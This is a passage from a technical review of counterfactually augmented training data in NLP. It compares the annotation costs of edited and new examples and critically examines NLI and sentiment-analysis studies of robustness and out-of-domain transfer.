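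Editing saved no time. Annotators spent 3 to 4 minutes on each premise, or 60 to 80 seconds per sentence pair, in both editing versions of the task and in the standard one. The researchers ran the versions one after another, starting with the standard one, so if practice makes annotators faster, these figures slightly understate how long editing takes relative to the standard version.

Word counts may explain this. Hypotheses made by editing the premise averaged 15 to 17 words, compared with 10 or 11 for those written from scratch, but both kinds had roughly 2 to 5 words that did not appear in the premise. Annotators who edited kept more of the premise but still came up with nearly as much new material. Most of the effort probably went into thinking of something that was true, false or undecided, and starting with the premise already in the text box does not help much with that.

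The researchers collected 8,500 training pairs with each version, so all their comparisons use training sets of the same size. In the table below, the first column shows the accuracy of a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model on held-out pairs of the same kind (lower is better). The second column shows the MNLI accuracy of a model that saw both sentences.

| Training data | Hypothesis only | MNLI | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
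|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 57.9 | 81.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Edited from the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edited from a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| No NLI training | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

Editing weakened the shortcuts. Of the 255 hypotheses written from scratch that contained "never", 231 were contradictions. In the hypotheses edited from the premise, the four words most strongly tied to a label included no negation words.

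The weaker shortcuts did not clearly improve results on MNLI, where one editing version scored 1.7 points below writing from scratch and the other 1.1 points above. Both editing versions did worse than writing from scratch on a separate set of difficult NLI examples written by experts. They scored 35.5 and 33.9, against 40.5, on a correlation measure where 100 is perfect.

The study was mainly about transfer learning, which the last two columns cover. The researchers trained RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model, first on one of the NLI datasets and then on each task in SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. All the NLI datasets helped, but the one written from scratch helped most with both models.

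Bowman and colleagues call the edited data "substantially worse" for transfer. That description fits RoBERTa, with a deficit of 1.9 to 2.6 points, better than XLNet, with 0.5 to 0.7. Nearly half of RoBERTa's deficit comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a task on which few of the models beat chance. The safer conclusion is that editing brought no benefit. The published averages closely match the sum of the eight task scores divided by nine instead of eight, which does not change the ranking.

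These results bear on CAD only indirectly, because the annotators did not start from a labelled example and flip its label, and were not asked to keep their changes small. They could delete the existing text and write their own. The experiment is good evidence that pre-filling the text box does not make NLI annotation faster, but weaker evidence about how long a minimal, label-changing edit takes.

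### Is an edit cheaper?

Khashabi and colleagues got the ratio of 0.33 by dividing the $0.20 they paid for each edited question by $0.60, their guess at the price of a new one, since they did not know what BoolQ had cost. Nobody was paid to write BoolQ's questions. The expense was in finding a passage that answered each one, which Clark and colleagues call "quite expensive" because annotators had to search whole Wikipedia articles. An edited question reuses its seed's passage and avoids that search, so the true ratio for BoolQ might be lower than 0.33.

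The conclusion also has some room for error, since at $0.20 an edit, the ratio stays at or below 0.6 as long as a new question costs at least $0.33. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports paying $0.30 or $0.40 for each new NLI hypothesis, depending on the source text, with a target wage of $15 an hour. If a new question cost the same, the ratio would be between 0.50 and 0.67, close to the break-even point.

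The $0.20 may be the less reliable of the two figures. At $15 an hour, it pays for 48 seconds of work. Gardner and colleagues needed about 16 hours to edit and check their 339 BoolQ questions, or nearly 3 minutes each, although they were experts and may have been more careful. Khashabi and colleagues do not break their price down, so it is unclear whether it covers checking. If it doesn't, and checking added $0.40 to every question, an edited question would cost $0.60 and a new one $1.00, and the ratio would rise to 0.6.

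For NLI, the available figures are less favourable to editing. The table sets the prices and times side by side.

| Cost of an edit | Cost of a new example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20, yes/no question (Khashabi and colleagues) | $0.60, assumed by the same researchers | 0.33 |
| $0.20, yes/no question (Khashabi and colleagues) | $0.30–$0.40, NLI hypothesis (*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*) | 0.50–0.67 |
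| 60–80 seconds, NLI hypothesis (Bowman and colleagues) | 60–80 seconds, measured in the same study | about 1 |
| $0.65, NLI revision (Kaushik and colleagues) | $0.30–$0.40, NLI hypothesis (*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*) | 1.6–2.2 |

Only the third row compares two measurements from the same study. The last row combines different workers and pay rates, so the exact ratio means little, but the direction is plausible. Someone writing a new hypothesis can choose any easy sentence, while someone revising one has to find a small change that produces a particular label and still makes sense.

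Prices also depend heavily on the task, so no single cost ratio could cover all of the following jobs. *CEBaB* (2022) reports paying $0.25 for each edit that changed or hid a review's opinion of one aspect of its subject. *WANLI* (2022) paid only $0.12 per NLI example, but its workers labelled an existing pair and revised it only if they thought it needed improvement. At the other extreme, *BC Protocol* (2026) still uses a figure of 4 to 5 minutes per manual rewrite as part of the case for its method, which collects experts' reasoning through dialogue.

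### Later summaries of the BoolQ study

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues say that the BoolQ study by Khashabi and colleagues found "little benefit" from edits after controlling for dataset size and cost. This summary is fair about size, because the study found parity at 3,700 questions, and in its appendix edited data did no better or worse on every test except the crowd edits. But it is unfair about cost as it stands, since the study's main finding was that edits help on a fixed budget when they are cheap enough. Huang and colleagues are more accurate elsewhere in the paper, where they say that edited data do no better if an edit is no cheaper than a new example.

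Joshi and He came closer with their summary that edits help only when they are "much cheaper" than ordinary examples, but Khashabi and colleagues put the threshold at 0.6, which they describe as only moderately cheaper. Joshi and He also cite Bowman and colleagues as reporting that the costs are similar. Similar costs are a reasonable objection to buying edits for NLI, but they do not refute the price of edits for yes/no questions, where the text and the editing task were different.

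Huang and colleagues also used the timing result in their conclusion, arguing that if edits take about as long as new examples, there is no obvious value in paying crowdworkers for edits as training data. This argument also requires that edited data have no advantage over the same amount of new data. Bowman and colleagues had supplied some evidence that the labour is equal, and Huang and colleagues tested for an advantage at equal size using the NLI revisions from the 2019 study.

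## The 2020 SNLI replication at equal training size

Huang and colleagues tested whether the NLI revisions from the 2019 study help a model classify text other than photo captions. Adding the revisions to the seeds raised accuracy on MNLI, but an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs did at least as well. On a stress test for negation words, models trained on the augmented set did worse than those trained on the seeds alone.

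The study is a short paper for ACL's *First Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2020), which accepted 18 of 35 submissions. The organizers wanted to publish more ideas that had failed, especially ones that many practitioners would have thought reasonable to try. The workshop selects for negative results, just as most conferences select for positive ones, so readers have to judge the result by the study's design.

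### The training sets

Huang and colleagues trained models on three kinds of data:

- the augmented set of 8,330 pairs
- random samples of about 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs
- the 1,666 seeds alone

The training sets allow both an additive and a size-matched comparison. The researchers drew five ordinary samples so that the result would not depend on a single draw. They could not do the same for the augmented data because only one augmented dataset existed. They could have trained on random subsets of its families, but this would have made a small dataset even smaller.

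Kaushik and colleagues had dropped pairs without a full set of valid revisions, so the seeds are not quite a random sample of SNLI. The remaining pairs may be slightly clearer than average, but the filter removed so few pairs that its effect is probably small.

### The training runs

The model was RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard RoBERTa models. Two fine-tuning runs on the same few thousand examples can differ noticeably in accuracy because of the random starting values and the order of the examples. Huang and colleagues therefore did 20 runs in each round of training. For each run, they randomly chose one of three learning rates (how far each update moves the model's weights), a batch size (how many examples go into each update) of 32 or 64, and a random seed.

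They compared the median scores of these runs, so the result could not depend on one good run or one setting that happened to suit a particular dataset. They do not specify whether each of the five ordinary samples had its own 20 runs, for a total of 100.

Each run made up to 20 passes through the training data but ended sooner if the model stopped improving on a separate validation set (early stopping). The researchers chose this limit, which is high for fine-tuning, because the datasets were small and earlier work had found that longer training gives steadier results.

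The same number of passes takes more updates on a larger dataset. At a batch size of 32, 20 passes take about 5,200 updates on the augmented set and about 1,040 on the seeds. The additive comparison therefore gives the augmented model up to five times as many updates, as well as more text. The size-matched comparison does not have this problem.

The validation sets also differed, because the researchers used each training set's own validation set. The 2019 validation data include 200 seeds and their 800 revisions. If the seed models used only the 200 seeds, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for all 1,000 pairs. Early stopping would then be less reliable for the seed models, which could make the augmented data look slightly better in the additive comparison.

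The size-matched comparison uses different validation sets for the augmented and ordinary data. Revised pairs make up four-fifths of the augmented validation set, so training on augmented data stops at a point that suits revised pairs, while training on ordinary data stops at a point that suits ordinary pairs. Someone who bought augmented data would probably also validate on it, so this is a realistic test of the whole method. It is a less clean test of the training data alone, because that would require the same validation set for all the models.

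### Results on MNLI

The out-of-domain test was MNLI's validation set of about 20,000 pairs, half from the same five sources as MNLI's training data and half from five others. That division matters only for models trained on MNLI, so Huang and colleagues combined the halves.

The models trained on the augmented set had a higher median accuracy than those trained on the seeds alone, but no higher than those trained on ordinary samples of the same size. Huang and colleagues describe the augmented and ordinary results as similar. Adding the revisions improved out-of-domain generalization, but a comparison with the seeds alone would not have shown that adding 6,600 ordinary pairs improves it too.

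The test set of 20,000 pairs is large enough that the choice of examples adds a margin of error of at most 0.7 points to any score, so differences between training runs probably matter more. But the researchers give no confidence interval for the gap between the augmented and ordinary models. The result is stronger evidence against a large advantage for the revisions than against a small one.

### What differs from the 2019 experiment

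Kaushik and colleagues had already matched training sizes by comparing the augmented pairs with 8,300 ordinary ones. The table shows how the two NLI experiments differ.

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented training set | 8,330 pairs | The same 8,330 pairs |
| Ordinary set of equal size | One sample | Five samples |
| Model | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| Reported score | One per training set | Median of repeated runs |
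| Tests | SNLI pairs and revisions of them | MNLI, stress tests and expert-written diagnostics |

The change of test is the likeliest reason for the different conclusions, since MNLI doesn't reverse SNLI's accidental patterns as the held-out revisions do.

MNLI is also more similar to SNLI than the term "out-of-domain" suggests. In the standard evaluation described in Stanford course slides (2020), the same process produces the training and test data. MNLI departs from this only partly, because it uses new kinds of premises but much the same instructions for writing hypotheses.

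The change of model from BERT to RoBERTa is harder to dismiss, because Huang and colleagues did not test their models on held-out revisions. If RoBERTa gained as much on those revisions as BERT had, the MNLI result would be direct evidence that the gain does not carry over to other text. If RoBERTa gained much less, a better pretrained model might have had less to learn from the edits. Testing both models on both kinds of data would distinguish these possibilities, but neither study did so.

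### Ten narrower tests

A model can score well on MNLI overall and still have a specific weakness, so Huang and colleagues also tested on ten categories of diagnostic examples. Six of the categories are the stress tests that Naik and colleagues generated automatically.

| Stress test | How the examples differ from ordinary ones | Weakness it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | The hypothesis repeats the premise with one word replaced by its opposite | Treating similar wording as entailment |
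| Numerical reasoning | The hypothesis changes a quantity or adds "more than" or "less than" | Ignoring numbers |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" follows the hypothesis | Treating a lack of shared words as a sign against entailment |
| Negation | "and false is not true" follows the hypothesis | Treating negation words as a sign of contradiction |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" follows the premise five times | Being distracted by irrelevant text |
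| Spelling error | The hypothesis contains a misspelled word | Depending on exact spelling |

The correct answer in the antonymy test is always contradiction, so a model can score well by predicting contradiction too often. The same bias lowers its score on the negation test. A high antonymy score and a low negation score could therefore have a single cause.

The other four categories come from the diagnostic set of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Experts wrote these examples by hand to cover word meaning, sentence structure (who did what to whom), logic and background knowledge. The labels are not equally common, so Huang and colleagues measured performance with a correlation coefficient called *R*₃ instead of accuracy. For *s* examples, of which the model labels *c* correctly, the formula is:

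$$R_3 = \frac{cs - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\right)}}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the number of times the model predicts label *k*, and *t*ₖ is the number of times that label is correct. A perfect model scores 1. Suppose 50 of 100 examples are entailments and a model always answers "entailment". Its accuracy is 50%, but the numerator is 50 × 100 − 100 × 50, or zero. The denominator is also zero, and by convention the score is then zero, so always guessing the most common label doesn't raise the score.

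On most of the ten categories, the augmented set and the ordinary samples gave similar results, as they had on MNLI. The exception was the negation test, where the augmented models had a lower median accuracy than both the ordinary models and the seed models. The drop relative to the seed models is more surprising, because the augmented set contains every seed plus 6,664 human-edited examples, and adding those examples made the models worse on this test.

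Huang and colleagues describe this finding fairly in their abstract, where they write that augmentation "can hurt performance". But their claim in the introduction that it "yields *less* robust models" is too broad a conclusion to draw from one category out of ten.

### Why negation might get worse

Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions may have strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that was already present in the seeds.

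Revising a premise should weaken the link between a hypothesis's wording and its label, because the same hypothesis then appears once under each label. Revising a hypothesis can strengthen that link, because workers often inserted "no" to write a contradiction.

The rates for SNLI as a whole allow a rough estimate of which effect is larger. Negation words appear in 3.3% of contradictions, and 58.4% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. If the seeds are typical, about 18 of their 555 contradictions contain a negation word, and so do about 13 of the other seeds. Revising the premises turns these 31 pairs into 93, with 31 under each label.

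Workers also wrote about 1,110 new contradictory hypotheses and 2,220 with other labels. The table is based on the assumption that those 2,220 contain negation as rarely as ordinary hypotheses with the same labels, which adds about 26 pairs with negation. We don't know how often workers used negation to write a contradiction.

| Training data | Contradictions with negation | Other pairs with negation | Share that are contradictions |
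|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 18 | 13 | 58% |
| Seeds and revised premises | 31 | 62 | 33% |
| All revisions, negation in 4% of new contradictions | 75 | 88 | 46% |
| All revisions, negation in 8.3% of new contradictions | 123 | 88 | 58% |
| All revisions, negation in 15% of new contradictions | 198 | 88 | 69% |

On these assumptions, the link becomes stronger than in the seeds if workers used negation in more than about 8% of the contradictions they wrote. That seems quite possible, and it would mean the harm from the revised hypotheses outweighed the benefit of the revised premises. Huang and colleagues do not report the counts, but Joshi and He later measured the link in the same data.

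The number of examples may matter as well as the share. A model trained on the seeds might barely learn the shortcut, because they contain only about 31 relevant pairs. An ordinary sample of 8,300 would have about 155, with the same 58% share. Since the augmented models did worse than the ordinary ones too, the number of negation examples is probably not the whole explanation.

The augmented models may instead cope badly with any strange addition to a sentence. This seems less likely, because the word-overlap and length-mismatch tests add equally strange phrases without a negation word, and Huang and colleagues single out the negation test. A more direct check would be to count how many of the additional errors were wrong predictions of contradiction. If most were not, the earlier explanation would be doubtful.

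The test also doesn't quite match the explanation. Huang and colleagues write that "and false is not true" introduces the word "no", but the phrase contains "not". The workers commonly inserted "no" in their edits, so the model would have to generalize from "no" to "not". A pretrained model could easily do that, since the two words are closely related.

The negation test is also limited to one odd phrase, so it is weaker evidence about how the models would handle "never" or "nobody" in an ordinary sentence.

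### A test that every model failed

Huang and colleagues also used HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. It tests whether a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from the premise's words. For example, "The doctor thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the doctor".

The models consistently scored below 3% on HANS, so the researchers left out the detailed results. HANS has two equally common labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on the whole set. The 3% figure therefore probably refers to the non-entailment half. Scores this low cannot show which training set is better, so the HANS results are not evidence for or against the revisions.

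The revisions were unlikely to help on this test in any case. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that models ignore word order mainly because crowdsourced NLI data contain few examples in which sentence structure matters, so they added MNLI sentences with altered syntax to the training data. The 2019 workers made different kinds of changes. Kaushik and colleagues list common types of edits to premises and hypotheses, such as substituting entities, changing numbers and adding details, but none that only rearranges the words.

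### Does more varied wording explain the gain?

Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words) in each training set to investigate why the revisions helped on MNLI compared with the seeds alone.

| Sequence length | Seeds | Augmented set | Ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| 2 words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
| 3 words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
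| 4 words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

The revisions roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences. Huang and colleagues suggest that this variety may explain the improvement over the seeds. On this view, the revisions helped because they contained new text, and flipping the labels may not have mattered.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is a correlation across three kinds of training set. The augmented set also has five times as many examples as the seeds, gives the model up to five times as many updates, and pairs similar sentences with different labels. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement.

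The comparison with ordinary data fits the hypothesis less well. The ordinary samples have 17,700 more four-word sequences than the augmented set, which has 21,000 more than the seeds. If accuracy rose steadily with variety, the ordinary models should have beaten the augmented models by nearly as much as the augmented models beat the seed models. Instead, the ordinary and augmented models performed similarly.

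Returns to variety might diminish, though, and a rough calculation shows how much. The seeds are themselves ordinary SNLI pairs, so the table gives the number of sequences for two sizes of ordinary dataset. If that number grows as a power of the number of pairs, the exponent is:

$$\frac{\ln(60.2/21.5)}{\ln(8300/1666)} \approx 0.64$$

At that rate, about 4,800 ordinary pairs would contain as many four-word sequences as the 8,330 augmented ones. If variety were all that mattered, the augmented set should perform like an ordinary set of 4,800 pairs. The difference in performance between training on 4,800 and 8,330 pairs might be too small to distinguish from variation between runs, so the MNLI result does not refute the hypothesis.

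The similar results on MNLI could also mean that the label changes helped enough to offset the narrower range of scenes and wording. In that case, the revisions would still not be better value for money, but their benefit would not come only from adding text.

To test whether the label changes matter, workers could rewrite each seed four times without changing its label. This would produce a dataset with the same scenes, the same size and, with some care, about the same number of distinct sequences. If the counterfactually augmented set still did better on MNLI, the label changes would be the likely reason. Huang and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their results don't separate the effect of changing labels from the effect of adding similar text.

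### How far the result extends

The experiment used one model and one set of revisions, which a single pool of crowdworkers wrote under the same instructions. It gives good reason to doubt that buying more revisions of this kind would improve NLI models on other text. It is weaker evidence against revisions written under different instructions, and it gives no reason to doubt the gains for film reviews, because the task and the test text were different.

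Huang and colleagues similarly limit their practical conclusion to crowdsourcing "under current protocols". They still recommend edited examples for testing models, and they suggest that experts could guide crowdworkers towards edits that counter known shortcuts. Given the negation result, experts could start by discouraging workers from using "no" to write contradictions and asking for more entailments that contain it.

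## Sentiment analysis: repeated gains and what they depend on

The size-matched results for sentiment are mixed, though better than those for NLI. Models trained on film reviews and their revisions have usually classified product reviews and tweets better than models trained on the same number of ordinary film reviews. But most of the gains shrank when Kaushik and colleagues repeated their comparison. In later work, there was no gain on Yelp in an experiment with RoBERTa, and there was a large loss on tweets in another experiment.

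### The 2019 comparison on balanced test sets

Kaushik and colleagues published their follow-up at ICLR 2021. They again compared training on 3,400 augmented film reviews with training on 3,400 ordinary ones, but this time the Amazon, Twitter and Yelp test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The table shows how many points higher each model scored when trained on the augmented set, first in the 2019 study and then in the follow-up.

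| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 15.7, then 4.3 | 9.3, then 8.7 | 12.1, then 4.0 |
| SVM | 2.4, then 4.8 | 5.3, then 3.7 | 5.8, then 3.7 |
| Bi-LSTM | 16.8, then 2.5 | 13.4, then 7.5 | 8.2, then 1.7 |
| BERT | 5.1, then 3.3 | 3.6, then 10.2 | 4.1, then 2.3 |

The augmented set scored higher in all 12 comparisons both times, but its average lead fell from 8.5 points to 4.7. Ten of the leads shrank and two grew.

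The change in label balance is one possible cause. Suppose a share *π* of the test examples are positive. If training on augmented data changes a model's accuracy on positive examples by Δ₊ and on negative ones by Δ₋, its overall accuracy changes by:

$$\pi\,\Delta_+ + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_-$$

In a hypothetical example, a model gains 20 points of accuracy on positive reviews and loses 10 on negative ones. Its overall accuracy rises by 15.5 points on a test set that is 85% positive, but by only 5 on a balanced one. Part of the larger gain comes from the model's greater tendency to answer "positive".

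The Naive Bayes scores on Amazon fit this explanation. The score with ordinary training data rose from 66.9% in the 2019 study to 74.3% in the follow-up, while the score with augmented data fell from 82.6% to 78.6%. Rebalancing can also increase augmented data's lead. On Twitter, BERT's score with augmented data hardly changed (82.9%, then 82.8%), but its score with ordinary data fell from 79.3% to 72.6%.

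The models probably explain little of the change, except for the Bi-LSTM, which was larger and had a different design in the follow-up. For the other three models, the two papers report identical scores on the IMDb test reviews and their revisions, so the new test sets are the more likely cause. But those sets may differ in more than label balance, such as in the products they cover. Kaushik and colleagues balanced the labels so that they could see when a classifier was close to guessing. Separate accuracies for positive and negative examples would show how much of the change came from label balance, but the published results give only overall accuracy.

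The augmented set's 10.2-point lead with BERT on Twitter calls for some caution. Elsewhere in the follow-up, BERT scored 76.4% on the tweets after training on only 1,707 ordinary reviews, more than the 72.6% it scored with 3,400. The augmented set therefore leads by 6.4 points in the additive comparison and 10.2 in the size-matched one, although the size-matched lead is usually the smaller of the two. The 72.6% may be an unlucky run, or additional film reviews may make a model worse at classifying tweets.

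### Why revisions might help

The follow-up also includes a simple mathematical account of why revisions should reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. In terms of film reviews, let *x*₁ stand for the wording that expresses an opinion, *x*₂ for the genre and *y* for the label. A hidden factor *z*, such as a film's budget, affects both the wording and the genre. If cheap films are more often horror films and also get harsher reviews, genre will correlate with the label without affecting it. Kaushik and colleagues write these relationships as linear equations, in which each *u* is independent random variation:

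$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

A linear regression that predicts *y* and observes *x*₁ exactly gives genre a weight of zero, because genre adds nothing once the wording is known. But if the regression observes *x*₁ with some random error, genre becomes useful as a further clue to the true wording. If σ² with a subscript is the variance of each random term and σ²ₑ is the variance of the error, the weight on genre becomes:

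$$\beta_2 = \frac{abc\,\sigma_e^2\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_z^2(b^2\sigma_2^2 + c^2\sigma_1^2) + \sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 + \sigma_e^2(c^2\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_2^2)}$$

If every constant and variance is 1, the regression gives wording a weight of 0.6 and genre a weight of 0.2. As the error grows, the weight on wording approaches zero and the weight on genre approaches 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited text is similar, because it represents the wording that matters only imperfectly.

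Revising the reviews removes the link between wording and genre, as in the earlier "horror" example. Genre then has a weight of zero in the regression, however large the error in *x*₁.

Kaushik and colleagues also consider the reverse causal direction, where the reviewer's opinion produces the wording. Genre then gets some weight even without measurement error, because wording is an imperfect guide to opinion. The editor is asked to write what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion, and this breaks the link between opinion and genre in this case as well.

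Kaushik and colleagues describe this analysis as speculative. It depends on the assumption that editors change the features that determine the label and leave the spurious ones alone. This assumption is more plausible for reviews than for natural language inference (NLI), where editors can leave a number that determines the label unchanged, or add a "no" that models learn to use as a shortcut.

The account also doesn't predict whether revised reviews or additional ordinary reviews should work better when the training sets are the same size. In the equations, the regression keeps relying on genre even with unlimited ordinary data, which favours revisions. But if the error comes from having too little training text, additional ordinary reviews should reduce it, and the equations don't determine which effect is larger at 3,400 reviews.

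### Replacing words with noise

The equations predict that adding error to the wording of the training text should make a model rely more on genre. If the wording already contains error, adding error to genre should make the model rely less on genre and more on wording. In the example above, an error of variance 1 in genre lowers the weight on genre from 0.2 to 0.125 and raises the weight on wording from 0.6 to 0.625.

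Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the 1,707 original training reviews. They put random words in place of either the words that editors had changed or the words that editors had left alone. They varied the share of those words that they replaced from 10% to 100% and averaged five runs at each level. The table shows accuracy at 100%.

| Model and test | No words replaced | All edited words | All unedited words |
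|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

On Yelp, replacing the edited words reduced both models' accuracy almost to chance. Replacing the unedited words lowered it much less, although reviews contain far more of them. On IMDb, the two kinds of replacement had similar effects. This is good evidence that the edited words contain most of the information a model can use on another kind of text.

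The prediction that noise in the unedited words improves out-of-domain accuracy has weaker support. The SVM gained 1.5 points on Yelp, but BERT lost 13.6. BERT's accuracy rose slightly at first, to 85.4% when 10% of the unedited words were random, then fell with more noise. BERT processes words in context, so reviews that were mostly random words may have caused the drop.

The SVM's IMDb scores are less certain than its Yelp scores. An appendix to the same paper gives 80.0%, instead of 87.8%, for an SVM trained on the same number of original reviews. If 80.0% is correct, replacing the edited words lowered the SVM's IMDb score by only about 3 points, which would make the contrast with Yelp even larger.

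Kaushik and colleagues also tried choosing the important words automatically, by taking those with the highest attention weights in a neural network. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell to 75.9% after they replaced those words and to 74.4% after they replaced the others. The human edits distinguished useful words from less useful ones much better than this method did.

Annotators can also mark a text's important words without rewriting it. In another set of film reviews, they highlighted the passages that justified each label. For Longformer, a pretrained model that accepts longer texts, accuracy on Yelp fell from 88.6% to 62.2% when the highlighted words were replaced with random ones, and to 84.7% when the other words were replaced instead. (The paper's text describes the second change as a gain of 3.9 points, but its table shows a loss.) The difference was much smaller for the SVM, which lost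 16.9 and 14.6 points respectively.

The NLI version of the experiment also used highlighted words rather than edits. It included only SNLI pairs with at least ten highlighted words. No neutral pairs had that many, so the model only had to choose between entailment and contradiction, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test | No words replaced | All highlighted words | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
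| SNLI | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
| MNLI, same sources as its training data | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| MNLI, other sources | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 |

Without the words that people had highlighted, BERT again did little better than guessing out of domain. But replacing the other words lowered its MNLI accuracy at every noise level, so the second prediction failed here. The loss from replacing highlighted words may also have been larger because the model saw more random text. Kaushik and colleagues point out that many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words.

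These results support the idea that people can identify the words that matter in a sentence pair. They don't show that revised pairs are better training data than new ones, because this experiment involved no training on revised pairs. Huang and colleagues compared the two and found no advantage for revised pairs. The follow-up doesn't cite their paper, so it isn't a reply to that result.

### Revisions without their originals

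The augmented reviews in the 2019 study differ from ordinary ones in that half are revisions and each revision appears alongside its original. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2019) separated these two differences with a third training set, which contained the same revisions but had unrelated reviews in place of their originals.

Schmaltz's classifier was a small neural network that took its input from BERT-large. He trained only this network and left BERT's own weights unchanged, whereas Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT-base. He tested the classifier on the original and revised IMDb reviews, the expert revisions by Gardner and colleagues, and 4,750 tweets with balanced labels.

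| Training reviews | Originals | Crowd revisions | Expert revisions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 92.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 90.6 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 64.2 |
| 1,700 unrelated originals and the same revisions | 89.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 75.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 93.0 | 87.9 | 81.4 | 72.0 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 93.0 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 66.9 |
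| 17,300 unrelated originals and 1,700 revisions | 93.0 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 76.5 |

In the smaller training sets, pairing contributed little to the gains on revised reviews. Unpaired revisions accounted for 7.0 of the 7.8 points gained on crowd revisions and 8.8 of the 10.6 points gained on expert revisions. The remaining 0.8 and 1.8 points amount to 4 and 9 reviews out of 488 and could easily be due to chance.

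Pairing may matter more when revisions are a small part of the training data. In the larger sets, unpaired revisions provided 2.3 of the 6.4 points gained on crowd revisions. The other 4.1 points, or about 20 reviews, appeared only when the training set also included the originals. On expert revisions, however, the unpaired set provided 6.7 of the 8.6 points.

Schmaltz attributes a large part of the gain on crowd revisions to their particular language. That language is distinctive enough that the same kind of classifier could tell original reviews from crowd revisions about 80% of the time. The classifier was more accurate on negative reviews (84%) than on positive ones (75%).

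Besides adding unfamiliar wording, unpaired revisions help balance how often a word appears under each label. Suppose again that 80 of 100 reviews mentioning "horror" are negative. Revision reverses the labels, so 80 of the revised reviews are positive. If 100 unrelated reviews mentioning "horror" replace the originals, about 80 of those will be negative, so the word still appears about equally often under each label.

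Schmaltz's control shows that a model can get most of the benefit on revised reviews without seeing both versions of a review, at least when half the training set consists of revisions. It can't show whether the benefit comes from the reversed labels or from the editors' wording. Testing this would require editors to rewrite reviews without changing their labels, as in the experiment suggested earlier for NLI.

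Schmaltz also tested whether the classifier based its decisions on the words that editors had changed. The measure, F₀.₅, runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes wrongly marked words more heavily than missed ones. On original test reviews, the classifier scored 10.5 when trained on the smaller ordinary set, 15.8 on the unpaired set and 20.1 on the paired set. The apparent advantage of pairing disappeared after Schmaltz used 245 reviews with word-level labels to adjust the threshold for marking a word. The classifier then scored 32.4 with either the paired or the unpaired set, and 26.2 with the ordinary set.

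### Conflicting results on tweets

On tweets, the paired revisions lowered accuracy in Schmaltz's smaller sets from 77.8% to 64.2%, the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues found. Schmaltz suggests that a model trained on pairs puts too much weight on the exact words that editors changed. BERT-large was case-sensitive here, so fewer of those words would appear in the same form in tweets.

To check this, Schmaltz repeated the test with the version of BERT-base that Kaushik and colleagues used, which ignores capitals. The scores are percentages of tweets labelled correctly.

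| Training reviews | 3,400 in total | 19,000 or more in total |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Originals and their revisions | 73.5 | 72.6 |
| Unrelated originals and revisions | 75.2 | 76.9 |

The loss in the smaller sets shrank to 2.2 points, so capital letters may explain much of the original loss. Paired data still gave no gain at 3,400 reviews, while Kaushik and colleagues reported a gain of 10.2 points at that size. The remaining disagreement could come from leaving BERT's weights unchanged or from the choice of tweets. Kaushik and colleagues used the development portion of the Twitter dataset in 2019, while Schmaltz used the test portion.

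In all four comparisons on tweets, the unpaired revisions did better than the paired ones, by 1.7 to 10.9 points. On this evidence, having both versions of a review does not help on tweets and may hurt. But Schmaltz reports single scores instead of averages over repeated runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Unpaired revisions seem to help in the larger sets, where they outperform the same number of originals by 4.5 points for BERT-large and 8.4 for BERT-base. However, both models did worse on tweets after training on 19,000 originals than on 3,400. BERT showed the same pattern in the follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues, which makes an unlucky run a less likely explanation. Perhaps training on more film reviews makes a model more specialized in films.

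In size-matched comparisons on tweets, the ordinary set of equal size may not be the best alternative to revised reviews, because a much smaller ordinary set gave similar results. BERT-base scored 76.9% when trained on 19,000 unpaired reviews, only 1.2 points more than when trained on 3,400 original reviews. BERT-large scored 1.3 points less with the larger unpaired set than with the smaller ordinary one.

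### Replacing originals instead of adding to them

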